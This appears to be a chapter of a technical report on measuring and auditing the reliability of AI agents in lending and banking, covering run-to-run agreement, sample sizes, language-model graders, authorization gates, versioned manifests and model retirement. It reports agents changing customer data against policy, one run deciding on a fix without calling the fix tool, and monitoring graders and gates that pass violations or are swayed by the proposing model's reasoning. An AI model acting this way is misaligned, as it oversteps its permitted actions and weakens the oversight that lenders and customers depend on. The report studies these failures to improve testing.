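There are two common ways to calculate agreement. Modal agreement is the share of runs that gave the most common result. Unanimity is the share of cases in which all runs gave the same result. If a model has two possible answers to a case and gives the more common one with probability *p*, the chance that *k* independent runs agree is

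unanimity = *p*^*k* + (1 − *p*)^*k*

Khatchadourian calculates that, for *p* = 90%, the same model's answers all agree 73% of the time across three runs but only 43% across eight. Unanimity figures are therefore comparable only if they come from the same number of runs.

When the right result is known, pass^k gives the probability that all of *k* runs succeed. For an agent that succeeds with probability *p* in every run, it is simply *p*^*k*. In practice *p* is unknown and differs between tasks, so researchers run each task *n* times, count the successes *c*, and calculate

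pass^k = average over all tasks of C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs out of *n*. A task with four successes in five runs contributes 6/10 to pass^2 and nothing to pass^5.

The similarly named pass@k is the probability that at least one of *k* runs succeeds. It suits work such as coding, where someone can test ten drafts and keep the best, but not actions such as paying out a loan, where the first attempt takes effect. The two measures can differ widely. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues, 2026) tested a GPT-5 agent that operates a computer. It succeeded at least once in ten runs on about 78% of tasks, but in all ten on only about 36%.

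Newer models can be much more consistent across runs. In *cua-speedrun* (2026), OpenAI's Astra got full credit in all five runs on 42 of 50 computer tasks, in four runs on two tasks, and in none on the other six. The two results come from different tasks, so the difference between them doesn't measure progress.

Removing randomness from the model does not guarantee repeated success. When Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues set the temperature to zero and used batch-invariant computation, pass^3 rose by about five percentage points for two small models but fell from 22% to 17% for a third. Clearer instructions helped more consistently, raising GPT-5's pass^3 from 45% to 58%. The researchers wrote those instructions using the scripts that graded the tasks, so an ordinary user could not expect quite as large a gain.

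The compliance rate is

compliance rate = runs with no violation / all runs

A run counts as clean only if it breaks none of the rules, so a high rate of clean runs is harder to reach when there are more rules. If an agent keeps each of 20 rules in 99.5% of runs, and the violations are independent, only about 90% of its runs are clean.

### How many runs are enough

An agent with a compliance rate of 99% has a 37% chance of completing 100 runs without a violation, since 0.99^100 = 0.37. A clean test of that size is therefore weak evidence that an agent complies more than 99% of the time. In general, if the violation rate is *r*, the chance of *n* clean independent runs is (1 − *r*)^*n*. Setting this to 5% and solving for *r* gives the upper limit on the violation rate at 95% confidence, which is roughly 3/*n*. After 300 clean runs, the true rate could still be about 1%, or 1,000 violations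 a year for a company that makes 100,000 decisions a year. Lowering the limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean runs.

This calculation assumes independent runs, and repeats of one case usually aren't independent. An agent that misreads "no history of late payments" as a history of late payments may do so every time, and one that reads it correctly may never fail on that file. Repeats show how much the agent varies on a case, but only different cases show which circumstances make it fail. The table gives the highest violation rate that 300 clean runs leave open, depending on how the team divides them:

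| Test | If repeats are fully independent | If each case always gives the same result |
|---|---|---|
| 300 cases, once each | 1% | 1% |
| 60 cases, 5 times each | 1% | 5% |
| 10 cases, 30 times each | 1% | 26% |

Real systems fall between the last two columns. *Evaluating Local Language Model Agents for Data Engineering* (2026) ran 15 tasks five times each and found that treating all attempts as independent would typically make the confidence intervals about 1.5 times too narrow. Since an interval shrinks with the square root of the number of independent runs, those 75 attempts gave about as much information as 33 independent ones. The study therefore resamples whole tasks, keeping each task's repeats together.

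The choice of cases can also matter far more than the number of repeats. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) tested customer-service agents built on two GPT-4.1 models. Without extra safeguards, the agents changed data they should have left alone in 19.3% of airline runs but only 0.8% of retail runs. A test that used only retail cases would have missed nearly all of these errors.

Repeats are still useful, because a single run can't distinguish a case that the agent always fails from one it sometimes fails. In *ComponentBench* (2026), GPT-5 mini passed 52.5% of 278 tasks in each of two rounds, although the results of 17.3% of the tasks changed between them. Three to five runs of each case are enough to find many of the unstable ones, and a team can spend the rest of its budget on new cases.

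Comparing two versions of an agent takes more runs. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites an analysis of a 500-task coding benchmark in which detecting an improvement of two percentage points took about nine runs of each task, and detecting an improvement of one point took about 36. Yet *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) notes that many papers report a success rate from a single run.

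### The same decision by different paths

Khatchadourian's test of agents on invented transaction alerts was part of a larger study with DFAH, the Determinism-Faithfulness Assurance Harness, a framework for repeating and comparing runs. It also had agents decide whether to fix, escalate or quarantine 50 faulty data records. The study covers 2,957 runs, with three runs per case for hosted models and eight for models on a local computer. The table shows the share of cases in which all runs matched, for some of the models:

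| Task and model | Runs per case | Same decision | Same set of tools | Same sequence of tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts, GPT-OSS-20B | 8 | 86% | 100% | 92% |
| Alerts, Claude Sonnet 4 | 3 | 82% | 100% | 44% |
| Data records, GPT-OSS-20B | 8 | 84% | 80% | 74% |
| Data records, Claude Sonnet 4 | 3 | 84% | 56% | 26% |
| Data records, Claude Opus 4 (25 cases) | 3 | 64% | 36% | 20% |

On the alerts, Sonnet 4 always used the same tools for a given case but often changed their order or repeated a lookup, which may be harmless. On the data records, it used different tools from run to run in 44% of cases. For one record with a negative trade price, Sonnet 4 chose quarantine in all three runs but called the tool that alerts a person in only one.

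A model can also reach high agreement by doing nothing. Granite 3.3 made no tool calls in any of its 400 runs and so scored 100% in every column. The recording program may also have inflated agreement. When it could not find a decision in a model's text, it entered a default, which was "quarantine" for data records, and did not log that it had done so. *DFAH-Bench* (Khatchadourian, 2026) reports that Sonnet 4's most common decision was "quarantine" on 49 of the 50 records. The default may explain some of those, or the model may have given nearly every record the same answer.

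*DFAH-Bench* includes a better-recorded test of newer models. On July 23, 2026, GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 each handled 50 alerts and 50 data records three times. The program no longer filled in missing decisions, and it kept the inputs and results of each tool call as well as the tool's name. Ten of the 600 runs lacked a valid record. Khatchadourian dropped all three runs of each affected case, which left 570, and in one of the four groups that was one case fewer than the plan required. The table shows modal agreement:

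| What had to match | GPT-5.6 Terra | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | 95.1% | 94.2% |
| Sequence of tools | 69.4% | 66.9% |
| Sequence of tools, with inputs and results | 51.5% | 45.0% |

With three runs, modal agreement can't fall below 33%, because the most common result always includes at least one run. Agreement on the full paths was therefore not far from the minimum. The decision figures aren't directly comparable with those for the older models, which measure how often all runs gave the same decision. A modal agreement of 94–95% over three runs means that all three decisions matched in between 83% and 93% of cases.

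One of Sonnet 5's cases shows what can differ when the decision and the sequence of tools are the same. A data record lacked a CUSIP, the code that identifies a North American security:

| Call | Run 1 | Runs 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Get details of the problem | Done | Done |
| 2. Query reference data | Done | Done |
| 3. Search past fixes | Searches for "missing cusip ticker corporate_actions" and finds nothing | Search for "missing_cusip_ticker_lookup" and find a record of 50 earlier cases, resolved by escalation |
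| 4. Escalate to a person | Gives a reason | Give reasons in different words |
| Decision | Escalate | Escalate |

Runs 2 and 3 found a precedent for escalating, while run 1 reached the same decision without one. On a record whose precedent was against escalating, the failed search could have changed the decision. But the comparison also counts any change in the reason's wording as a different path, so the 45–52% figures overstate how often the agents' behavior differed in important ways.

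Average agreement can hide important exceptions. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 99.6% agreement for both decisions and tool sequences. But on one data record, all eight runs ended in a decision to fix the error, and in one of them the model never called the tool that applies the fix. A team should therefore look at every case where the decision stayed the same but the tool sequence changed. This check relies on complete records, because runs that all lack the same call still match.

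### Repeating an unjustified authorization

Agreement between runs is especially misleading when a gate has to authorize an action, because the gate can make the same mistake consistently. Khatchadourian tested this with a simulated bank whose agent proposes changes to customers' accounts. A gate should allow a change if the evidence supports it, block it if a rule forbids it, and hold it for review if evidence is missing. The two gates were DeepSeek v4.1 Flash, a general language model, and Jev, a commercial service that returns a probability for each of the three options.

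For a test with known answers, Khatchadourian constructed 36 situations, each in three versions. In one of them, an offer for referring new customers ended on September 15, 2025. If the date tool returns September 13, the right answer is to allow the referral. If it returns September 17, the gate should block it, and if the date is unavailable, it should ask for review. Each gate judged all 108 versions three times:

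| Result | DeepSeek gate | Jev gate |
|---|---|---|
| Usable answers | 316 of 324 | 321 of 324 |
| Average modal agreement | 93.1% | 98.7% |
| Answers that matched the rule | 82.6% | 54.5% |
| Versions answered wrongly all three times | 9 | 46 |
| Allowed although evidence was missing | 6 of 107 | 36 of 108 |
| Allowed although forbidden | 2 of 103 | 0 of 106 |
| Blocked although permitted | 0 of 106 | 40 of 107 |

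Jev repeated its own answers more often than the other gate but was also wrong more often. Its few missing answers don't affect this comparison, because Jev would have matched the rule in only 54.9% of cases even if all of them had been right. Confusing "block" with "review" is a less serious error, since both stop the action. The situations cover only six kinds of rule, and no independent expert checked the answers.

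In a smaller test based on another referral case, Jev allowed all 40 requests in which the date was missing. When the offer had expired, it allowed 18 of 20 requests if the input included the proposing model's reasoning, and one of 20 if it did not. Removing the reasoning also made the input shorter, so the test doesn't prove that the reasoning itself caused the difference. The result is still a good reason to test a gate both with and without the proposing model's reasoning.

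Khatchadourian also ran the agent three times on 90 banking tasks with each gate, and three times with only basic checks, such as whether a tool call had the right format. Across these and two smaller sets of tasks, 47 of 1,080 runs had no usable outcome, which ruled out the planned significance tests. On the banking tasks, the agent completed 121 of 270 runs with basic checks, 81 with the DeepSeek gate and 70 with the Jev gate, with ten, seven and seven outcomes unknown. The unknown outcomes could not change this order. Even if all seven unknown runs with each gate had succeeded, the Jev total would be 77, below the 81 known successes with DeepSeek, and the DeepSeek total would be 88, below the 121 with basic checks.

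The gates therefore reduced the number of completed tasks, but the test can't show whether they made the bank safer. A task may have failed because a gate rightly stopped an action, or because the action never reached a gate. If the input was longer than 90,000 bytes, the program held the action back without sending it to the gate. The DeepSeek gate gave a valid decision on 98% of the requests it answered, but on only 70% of the actions that needed one. A bank that reports a gate's compliance should count all the actions that needed a decision.

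### Language models as graders of compliance

Checking thousands of runs for violations takes people a long time, so many teams have another language model read the records. Such a grader can be very consistent and still miss most failures. Im had GPT-4.1 mini grade 2,160 runs of the airline and retail agents, and it gave the same verdict twice on 98.2% of them. The benchmark scores a run by comparing the final database with the correct one, and the grader's verdict matched that score on only 56.2% of runs. The grader passed 929 of the 1,007 runs that failed the benchmark.

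Two people also labeled 120 of the runs. In 11 of them, they confirmed that the agent had changed data when it should not have, for example by canceling a reservation against the airline's policy. The grader passed all 11. Giving it the policy didn't help, and with the complete conversation it caught at most one. A stronger grader passed six. With the policy in its prompt, it caught all 11 but also failed most of the correct runs. The conversations with violations often ended politely with a satisfied customer, which may have made the violations easy to overlook.

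A rule that uses no language model and fails any run in which the agent made a change when the task called for none caught all 11. This is less impressive than it seems, because Im used the same condition in defining the 11 cases. The rule also needs someone to specify in advance which requests should lead to a change, and it doesn't check whether a permitted change was the right one. It caught 24 of the 53 runs in which people faulted the agent's decision to change data or leave it alone, while the language-model graders caught between six and nine.

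People find compliance hard to judge too. Im and a second annotator agreed on whether an agent had followed the policy in 74% of runs, even after meeting to align their criteria. Calling every run compliant would have matched the final labels 69% of the time, more often than any of the four main automatic methods did.

High agreement with a grader can be almost meaningless if violations are rare or if both sides usually give the same answer. Researchers therefore use Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

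*κ* = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. In *AgentLTL* (2026), a language model and a rule-based check each judged whether the record supported agents' answers. The model found support for 6.4% of answers and the check for 20.9%. Two judges who randomly marked those shares of answers as supported would agree 75.4% of the time. The observed agreement was 77.6%, so kappa was only 0.09.

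Stronger models and a majority vote don't reliably solve the problem. In *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026), a committee of Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 reviewed 30 runs from one benchmark. People had found violations in five of the runs. The committee found one of these and also reported two violations where people saw none.

Graders do better with narrow questions. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a language model that checked one specific criterion at a time agreed with people on 86.7% of responses, nearly as often as people agreed with each other (88.9%). *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) found strong agreement on checks such as which files a coding agent had read, but not on whether the agent had followed its instructions throughout a long log.

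A team should therefore check as many of its rules as possible with code. *PROBE* (Mishra, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) did this for a simulated flight-booking agent with 20 policies. Code could check 16 of them, such as the limit on passengers. The other four needed judgment, such as whether the customer had explicitly confirmed a booking.

For rules that need judgment, the team can test the grader before relying on it. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) required a kappa of at least 0.70 against human labels, and at most 15% false accusations, on two sets of 30 examples. Only two of the candidate models passed. Thirty examples is a small set, and it must include enough real violations to show what share the grader catches. Im's stronger grader, without the policy, caught five of 11, or 45%. If it found no violations in 300 independent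 runs, the true violation rate could still be as high as about 2.2%, compared with 1% for a perfect grader.

### Fifteen models over two years

Rabanser and colleagues combine several of these measurements in a study of 15 models released between March 2024 and May 2026. The models worked on 165 general tasks, such as finding facts on the web, and 26 airline customer-service tasks, with five runs per task. The customer-service benchmark originally had 50 airline tasks, but earlier researchers had found errors in 24. The study divides reliability into four dimensions, borrowed from fields such as aviation and nuclear power:

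| Dimension | Question | Measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Do repeated runs match? | Variation in results, paths and costs |
| Robustness | Does the agent cope with changes that should not matter? | Accuracy with reworded requests, changed data formats or failing tools, relative to normal accuracy |
| Predictability | Does the agent know when it is likely to be wrong? | Its stated confidence compared with its results |
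| Safety | How often does it break rules, and how badly? | A language model's assessment of each run |

The overall reliability score, which averages the first three dimensions, improved only a little over about 24 months, while accuracy rose much more. Reliability improved moderately in customer service and barely on the general tasks. Calibration, the match between stated confidence and actual success, improved noticeably, but consistency improved little.

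Part of the weak trend may come from the formula for scoring the consistency of results, which is (2*p* − 1)² for a task with success rate *p*. An agent that always fails a task scores 1, while a version that succeeds in four of five runs scores 0.36, although most users would prefer it. pass^k avoids this because an agent that always fails scores 0. Rabanser and colleagues want consistency to be separate from accuracy, since predictable failures are easier to guard against, but their overall score does not measure how useful an agent has become.

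Most models handled simulated time-outs and renamed data fields well, but many did worse when GPT-4o reworded the requests in the style of a hurried user, with typos, abbreviations and incomplete sentences, while keeping all the information. The latest models were generally somewhat better. A bank's tests therefore need several wordings of each case as well as repeats of the same wording.

Recent models broke far fewer rules in the customer-service tasks than earlier ones. The most common violations were wrong charges and refunds, and serious violations were rare. A language model did the grading, which the researchers list as a limitation. If it missed a similar share of violations for every model, the improvement is real but the true rates are higher than those reported.

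Rabanser and colleagues calculate safety as

safety = 1 − probability of a violation × average severity of violations

where severity is 0.25, 0.5 or 1. They keep this score out of the overall average because a rare catastrophe would disappear in it. For example, an agent that does severe damage in 1% of runs has a safety score of 0.99. If its average on the other three dimensions is 0.85, including safety would raise the total to 0.885, and the agent would look more reliable. The safety score has the same weakness on a smaller scale. An agent that commits a minor violation in 4% of runs also scores 0.99. A company should therefore count serious violations separately and set a limit for each kind.

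### Setting the threshold before the test

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard way to state such limits. The working draft comes from a group that includes MLCommons, a nonprofit that develops AI benchmarks, and a former acting head of the agency that supervises US national banks. Each profile describes one deployed agent, including how independently the agent works, in what setting, which actions it may and may not take, and which controls contain it.

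The draft proposal has five levels of autonomy. At T0, the agent only reads or suggests, and at T1, a person starts each action. At T2, the agent carries out multi-step tasks, but a person approves every important action. At T3, it works alone and asks for help when unsure. At T4, it acts without approval, while software blocks anything outside its limits. The proposal also sorts actions into 12 classes, mainly by how hard they are to undo. Reading data is at the bottom, moving money is much higher, and changing access rights and creating other agents are at the top.

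Before running any tests, the institution sets "floors", the minimum results that the agent must reach. Failing a critical floor blocks the profile however good the average performance is, and there is no combined score. For example, a T2 agent that reviews alerts about possible money laundering may read and analyze data, draft an account of the case and recommend a decision. Its floors include never attempting to close a case, file a report with the authorities or contact a customer, and never inventing facts in its drafts.

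Hsu and colleagues leave open how many times to repeat a test. A lender can work this out from the number of violations it is willing to accept. Suppose an agent will handle 20,000 applications a year. The lender decides on a yearly limit for each kind of violation, divides it by 20,000 to get the highest acceptable rate, and divides 3 by that rate to get the number of clean, independent cases it needs. If a person approves each action and catches nine errors in ten, the agent's own violation rate can be ten times higher, so the test can be a tenth of the size:

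| Violation | Limit per year | Highest rate without approval | Clean cases needed at T4 | Clean cases needed at T2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal note lacks a required field | 200 | 1% | 300 | 30 |
| Refusal notice gives a false reason | 20 | 0.1% | 3,000 | 300 |
| Loan paid into the wrong account | 1 in five years | 0.001% | 300,000 | 30,000 |

No lender will assemble 300,000 realistic test cases, so testing alone can't justify letting the agent choose the account. Ordinary code should pay only into an account that the lender has already verified, and the agent should have no permission to change it. The T2 column also depends on the reviewer catching nine errors in ten. Hsu and colleagues would classify an agent as T3 if the logs showed that people approved its actions by reflex, whatever the official procedure. If the grader catches only half of the violations, the lender needs twice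 as many test cases.

A strict limit will also reject some good systems. An agent with a true violation rate of 0.1% has a 26% chance of at least one violation in 300 cases, and would fail a test meant to rule out a rate of 1%. The lender could instead use about 475 cases and allow one violation. This gives the same protection against a rate of 1%, and the good agent passes 92% of the time. But the lender has to choose this rule before it sees any results, because the test doesn't give the stated protection if the lender allows a violation only after one has occurred.

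A team can also defeat a test by repeating it until the agent passes. An agent that complies in 99% of runs has a 37% chance of completing 100 runs without a violation, but about a 75% chance if the team may try three times and report the best result. The lender should count every attempt. After fixing a fault, it should test the new version on fresh cases. In the money-laundering example, the profile expires after one month, or sooner if the model, its tools, its range of cases or its controls change materially.

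## Versioned artifacts and complete records

A test result applies only to the version of the system that the team tested. To explain a decision made a year ago, a lender has to know which version was running and what it did. The lender therefore needs a complete record of each run and versioned artifacts, which are stored, numbered and unchangeable copies of everything the decision depended on.

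### Hashes and manifests

A manifest lists the exact versions of the files behind a decision or a test, usually by name, version number and hash. A hash is a short code that a program computes from a file's contents. With SHA-256, a common method, the code is always 64 characters long, and even the smallest change to the file produces a completely different one. The hash of "hello" begins with 2cf24dba and that of "Hello" with 185f8db3. If an auditor computes a stored prompt's hash and it matches the one in the manifest, the prompt is the one the lender listed.

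Soleimani used hashes this way in the study of recession scenarios. News headlines change every day, so Soleimani saved one set per country, recorded its hash and never queried the news service again. Each scenario's record also contains the hash of the prompt templates, so nobody can mistake the effect of a revised template for a difference between models.

A matching hash shows only that the contents are the same, not where the file came from, whether it is correct or whether the system used it. For example, the hash of a table of economic projections still matches if a program reads the wrong year's column. Soleimani's program therefore combines the projections for the G7 countries, compares the result with the International Monetary Fund's own figure for the group, and stops if they differ by more than 0.1 points.

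A mismatched hash also shows little about what changed. *DFAH-Bench* ended the hashed text with a line break in some experiments but not in another, so the same tool result would have different hashes. The lender therefore has to keep the files as well as their hashes. It should also store the manifests where the people who edit the files can't change them, since anyone who can change both can make them match.

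### One manifest, a year later

Suppose the lender refused the loan application from the first example on December 2, 2025. A language model read the income from the payslip, and ordinary code did the rest. The manifest might contain these entries, each with a hash where there is a file (the model is real, and the other details are invented):

| Item | Entry | Why an auditor might need it |
|---|---|---|
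| Model | claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929, on Anthropic's own platform | Another model might read the payslip differently |
| Settings | Temperature 0 and at most 200 tokens, as actually sent | They affect the output |
| Prompt | Payslip reader, version 4 | Version 3 had no instruction about weekly pay |
| Tool definitions | Bureau report request, version 2 | They determine which report the program ordered |
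| Retrieved document | Guide to payslip formats, version 5, section 3 | It was part of the model's input |
| Data snapshot | Application, payslip and bureau report as received | The bureau's data may have changed since |
| Parser | Version 3 | It turns the model's text into a number |
| Feature script | Version 6 | It computes the debt ratio and the utilization |
| Rules | Scorecard version 6; refuse below 160, approve from 180 | Later versions may score differently |
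| Scenario file | Regional recession, version 2 | The lender used it to choose the cutoff of 180 |
| Test set | 300 payslips, version 4 | It shows how accurate the lender had found the reader to be |

The record of the run holds the model's raw answer, the parsed income of $4,500, the four feature values, the score of 150, the refusal and the notice.

On December 2, 2026, an auditor asks why the lender refused this applicant and whether the refusal was a mistake. The auditor can find out in five steps:

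1. A program checks the stored files against their hashes.
2. The auditor compares the stored income with the payslip. Both are $4,500, so the model read it correctly.
3. The auditor runs version 6 of the feature script on the stored bureau report. The credit limit is blank, so the script substitutes the highest past balance and computes a utilization of 70%.
4. Version 6 of the scorecard gives 150 points, so the system followed its rules.
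5. The auditor enters the real limit of $15,000 and repeats the last two steps. The score rises to 205, so the applicant would have received the loan if the data had been complete.

These steps require the old data and code, but not the language model, which Anthropic had retired two days earlier. A new bureau report might include the credit limit, which would make the refusal look inexplicable. The current feature script, version 7, includes the payment on the new loan, so it would compute a debt ratio of 37% instead of 30%.

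### Reading, replaying and rerunning

If an agent had handled the whole application, the auditor might also want to know how it would act under other conditions. There are three ways to go back to a past case:

| Method | What stays the same | Question it answers | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the stored output | Everything | What did the agent do? | Only the record |
| Replay with frozen tool responses | The application and what the tools return | Would the agent, or a new version of it, act the same way on the same information? | A working model and saved responses |
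| Rerun with live tools | The application and the instructions | What would the system do today? | A working model and working tools |

If the agent makes a new call during a replay, such as ordering a second bureau report, an empty result may lead it to conclude that the applicant has no credit history. It is safer to stop the replay there and record that the agent took a different path. For the same reason, Khatchadourian wants records to distinguish a tool call that found nothing from one whose result nobody saved.

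### When every record lacks the same call

These methods work only if the record is complete, and you can't tell whether it is by comparing repeated runs. Khatchadourian demonstrated this in September 2026 with two small models, Qwen 3.5 and Granite 4.1 3B. Each model handled eight invented accounting cases three times, for 48 runs. In four of the cases, the model had to use three tools to fetch the ledger amount, the statement amount and the permitted difference. In the other four, the prompt contained these values. Each model's three runs of a case matched exactly in their decisions, tool calls, inputs and results.

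A program then made two altered copies of each record, one without the first tool call and one without any. The table shows how many records each check flagged:

| Check | Unchanged records | First call deleted | All calls deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do the three runs match? | 0 of 48 | 0 of 48 | 0 of 48 |
| Is the format valid? | 0 of 48 | 0 of 48 | 0 of 48 |
| Are the required tools present? | 0 of 48 | 24 of 48 | 24 of 48 |
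| Does the record match a separate log of completed calls? | 0 of 48 | 48 of 48 | 48 of 48 |

The three records of each case still agreed perfectly because they had all lost the same tool calls. The format check accepted even an empty list. The check for required tools missed the 24 runs in which the model had called tools it did not need. Only the separate log, which the program wrote as each tool finished, exposed every deletion.

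The setup nearly guaranteed this result, since the program altered only one of the two logs. It doesn't show how often real systems lose calls. Both logs also came from the same running program, so a fault could remove a call from both. A lender should therefore record each call where the tool runs, and regularly compare that log with a record made outside the agent's software. For example, if the bureau's invoice lists 1,000 credit reports and the log shows 980, the log is missing 20 calls. For money paid out, the lender can compare the log with the payment system's ledger.

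A complete record can still contain a wrong decision. In one case, the rule required escalation for any difference of $10 or more. Granite found a difference of $20 but chose "investigate" in all three runs.

### Answers that the model never gave

A record can also contain a decision the model never wrote. In Khatchadourian's earlier experiments, a parser extracted the decision from the model's text. When it found none, it entered the last option on the list without logging that this was a default.

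Nobody can now tell how many labels are defaults, so Khatchadourian calculated how many would overturn a result. Gemini 2.0 Flash's decisions agreed about five percentage points more often than its tool sequences. In the worst case, 16 defaults in 300 runs would eliminate that gap.

The same software also rewrote the logs of cases in which the decision had changed between runs, leaving their lists of tool results empty. This destroyed evidence in the cases that most needed explaining. Software should only add to logs, not rewrite them.

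If a lender's parser defaults to "refuse", a missing bracket in the model's answer could get an applicant rejected. The parser should instead record "no valid decision" and send the case to a person, and the lender should keep the raw text next to the parsed result. Khatchadourian's newer parser works more like this, but strictness can also change outcomes. In the banking experiment, the probabilities in three of the Jev gate's answers added up to 0.99 instead of 1, so the parser treated those answers as invalid and held the actions for review, whatever the gate had chosen. A change in the parser can change what the system does even if the model stays the same.

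### Testing a change and undoing it

Pradas-Gómez and colleagues require retesting after any change, with the same cases as before. This includes changes to the company's manuals, because their engineering agent follows them, and editing a manual can change the agent's behavior as much as editing the prompt.

Dingler (2026), in *From Prompt Engineering to Programmatic Prompting*, argues that companies should manage prompts like software. Dingler's example is a prompt for summarizing customer-support tickets. The prompt is only a few short sentences, but the file around it specifies:

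- **Version and owner:** version 7, owned by the support platform team.
- **Output:** a summary of at most 80 tokens and an urgency level of P1, P2 or P3.
- **Test set:** 114 tickets, refreshed every month from real ones.
- **Pass marks:** the right format in at least 99.5% of outputs, an urgency level that matches a written rubric in at least 97%, and no decline from version 6.

When the example's team switches to a newer model, agreement with the rubric falls from 97.4% to 91.2%. The report also shows that the new model rates nine P1 tickets as P2, so the team knows what to fix.

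The pass marks are less strict than they look, because a prompt that passes with 111 of 114 tickets right could have a true accuracy as low as about 92.5%, at 95% confidence. The monthly refresh also makes results from different months hard to compare, so the team has to run version 6 on the new tickets too.

Comparing two versions case by case reveals more than comparing their averages. Suppose the lender tests a new prompt for its payslip reader on the same 300 payslips as the old one (the figures are invented):

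| | New prompt right | New prompt wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Old prompt right** | 287 | 4 |
| **Old prompt wrong** | 7 | 2 |

Accuracy has risen from 97% to 98%, but only 11 results changed, with seven improving and four getting worse. If both prompts were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur 55% of the time, so the test is very weak evidence of an improvement. If the four new errors all come from reading weekly pay as monthly pay, the lender should reject the new prompt despite its higher accuracy. It should also run the old prompt twice to see how many results differ between identical runs.

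Someone should also read the new prompt. Dingler had a program repeatedly rewrite a prompt and keep the version that scored best on eight test tickets. That version included some of the model's deliberation and broke off mid-instruction.

Every round of testing costs money. Running 300 payslips three times takes 900 model calls, and an agent that makes ten calls per case would need 9,000. Dingler suspects that many teams skip testing for this reason. Skipping review can also cause problems. Dingler cites a case from May 2025, when an unreviewed change to the instructions for xAI's chatbot Grok put political content into thousands of unrelated conversations. xAI then announced that it would publish its prompts and require reviews of changes to them.

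A lender can limit the damage from a bad change by first using the new version on a small share of applications. If something goes wrong, the lender should return to the last complete manifest, not just the last prompt. Suppose the new prompt asks for yearly income and the new parser divides the answer by 12. If the lender restores only the old prompt, which asks for monthly income, the system will record $375 a month for an applicant who earns $4,500. Rolling back doesn't correct decisions the faulty version has already made, but the lender can use the manifests to find and reopen them.

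### When the provider changes the system

A lender that uses a hosted model doesn't control every change to it. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, the weights (the model's parameters) behind a model ID stay fixed, but the software around them, such as the request router, safety classifiers and sampling code, can change, which occasionally alters the model's behavior slightly. The manifest also needs the full ID because, for some older models, a short name such as "claude-sonnet-4-5" refers to the most recent dated version.

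Some services return a "system fingerprint", a code for the configuration that handled the request. A new fingerprint is a useful sign that the configuration has changed, but Microsoft warns that outputs can vary even when the seed and fingerprint are the same.

Faults can have much larger effects than planned changes. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three faults that overlapped in August and September 2025. One sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer texts. It affected 0.8% of requests at first and 16% in the worst hour, after a routine load-balancing change. Another occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The third sometimes dropped the most probable token from consideration. Anthropic's own evaluations did not catch the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes.

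The lender could run its 300 test payslips every day to look for such faults. If 0.8% of requests were misrouted, only two or three of the 300 would reach the wrong server, and the model might still read those payslips correctly. At 16%, about 48 would reach the wrong server. A daily test can therefore detect severe faults but easily miss small ones. Misrouting also varied by platform, peaking at 0.18% on Amazon's Bedrock service. If the lender records the platform and time of each request, it can at least find the affected decisions after a provider reports a problem, as OpenAI did for GPT-6.1 Sol in *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026).

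The software that runs an agent can fail while the model works normally. In April 2026, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced weeks of complaints to three changes in its agent products, and found that direct access to the models was unaffected. In a blog post with the same title, the software developer Willison (2026) quotes the description of one change. The program was supposed to clear old reasoning once when a user returned to an idle session, but it kept doing so on every turn, which made Claude seem forgetful. An agent's manifest therefore also needs to record the version of the surrounding software.

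### When the provider retires the model

Providers give notice before they retire a model, but the lender may have little time to test a replacement. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* and OpenAI's equivalent page set out these terms:

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum notice | 60 days for publicly released models | Six months for generally available models, three for specialized variants, and as little as two weeks for previews |
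| Recent example | Claude Opus 4.5: notice on November 23, 2026, retirement on January 22, 2027 | GPT-4o and GPT-4.1: notice on October 14, 2026, shutdown on January 14, 2027 |
| Afterward | Requests fail | Standard requests fail, but some customers may be able to pay for dedicated capacity |

The notice for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 was half the minimum that OpenAI now states for generally available models, so a lender should plan around the announced date rather than the general policy. Cloud companies that resell Claude may also set their own dates. Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights of its public models for at least as long as the company exists, but this doesn't give customers access to them.

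A replacement can be worse at a particular task even if it is better overall. Dingler cites a study in which GPT-4's accuracy on one task fell from 84% to 51% between its March and June 2023 versions. Sixty days is little time to test, correct and approve a new model, and the lender can't roll back to the old one once it is gone. The lender should therefore have a tested successor ready before the notice arrives.

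Old requests may stop working even while the model is still available. The version of Anthropic's interface dated October 21, 2026 rejects any request that contains a temperature setting, so an auditor who resends a stored request may get an error. OpenAI scheduled its service for storing reusable prompts to shut down on November 30, 2026, and told customers to move the prompt text into their own code. A lender should keep its own copies of prompts, test cases and results.

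### Running an open model instead

A lender can avoid the forced retirement of a model by running an open-weight one on its own servers. It can then keep the exact weights for as long as it likes, decide when to update the software, keep applicants' data in-house, and turn on deterministic inference.

In return, the lender has to buy or rent suitable chips, maintain the serving software and fix faults itself. To reproduce an old output exactly, it may need the old software and the same type of chip as well as the weights. Postponing updates to preserve that ability can leave security holes open. The available open models may also do the job less well. Soleimani recorded the exact revision of Llama-3.1-8B, but the model's answers still contradicted its arithmetic in most of the scenarios.

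A lender that runs a model on its own computers still has to verify which model is running. In the deletion test, Khatchadourian's program checked the installed models against their hashes before and after each turn. But the requests identified models by names that someone could reassign, so the checks did not prove which weights had produced each answer. The serving program should load the weights by hash and log that hash with each answer.

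For reading payslips, a hosted model with stored outputs is usually enough, because an auditor can compare each figure with the document. The case for self-hosting is stronger when the model advises on or makes the decision, because an auditor can find out what it would have done with a different file only by running the same model. A lender that can't run a good enough model itself should consider whether tested code could do that part instead.

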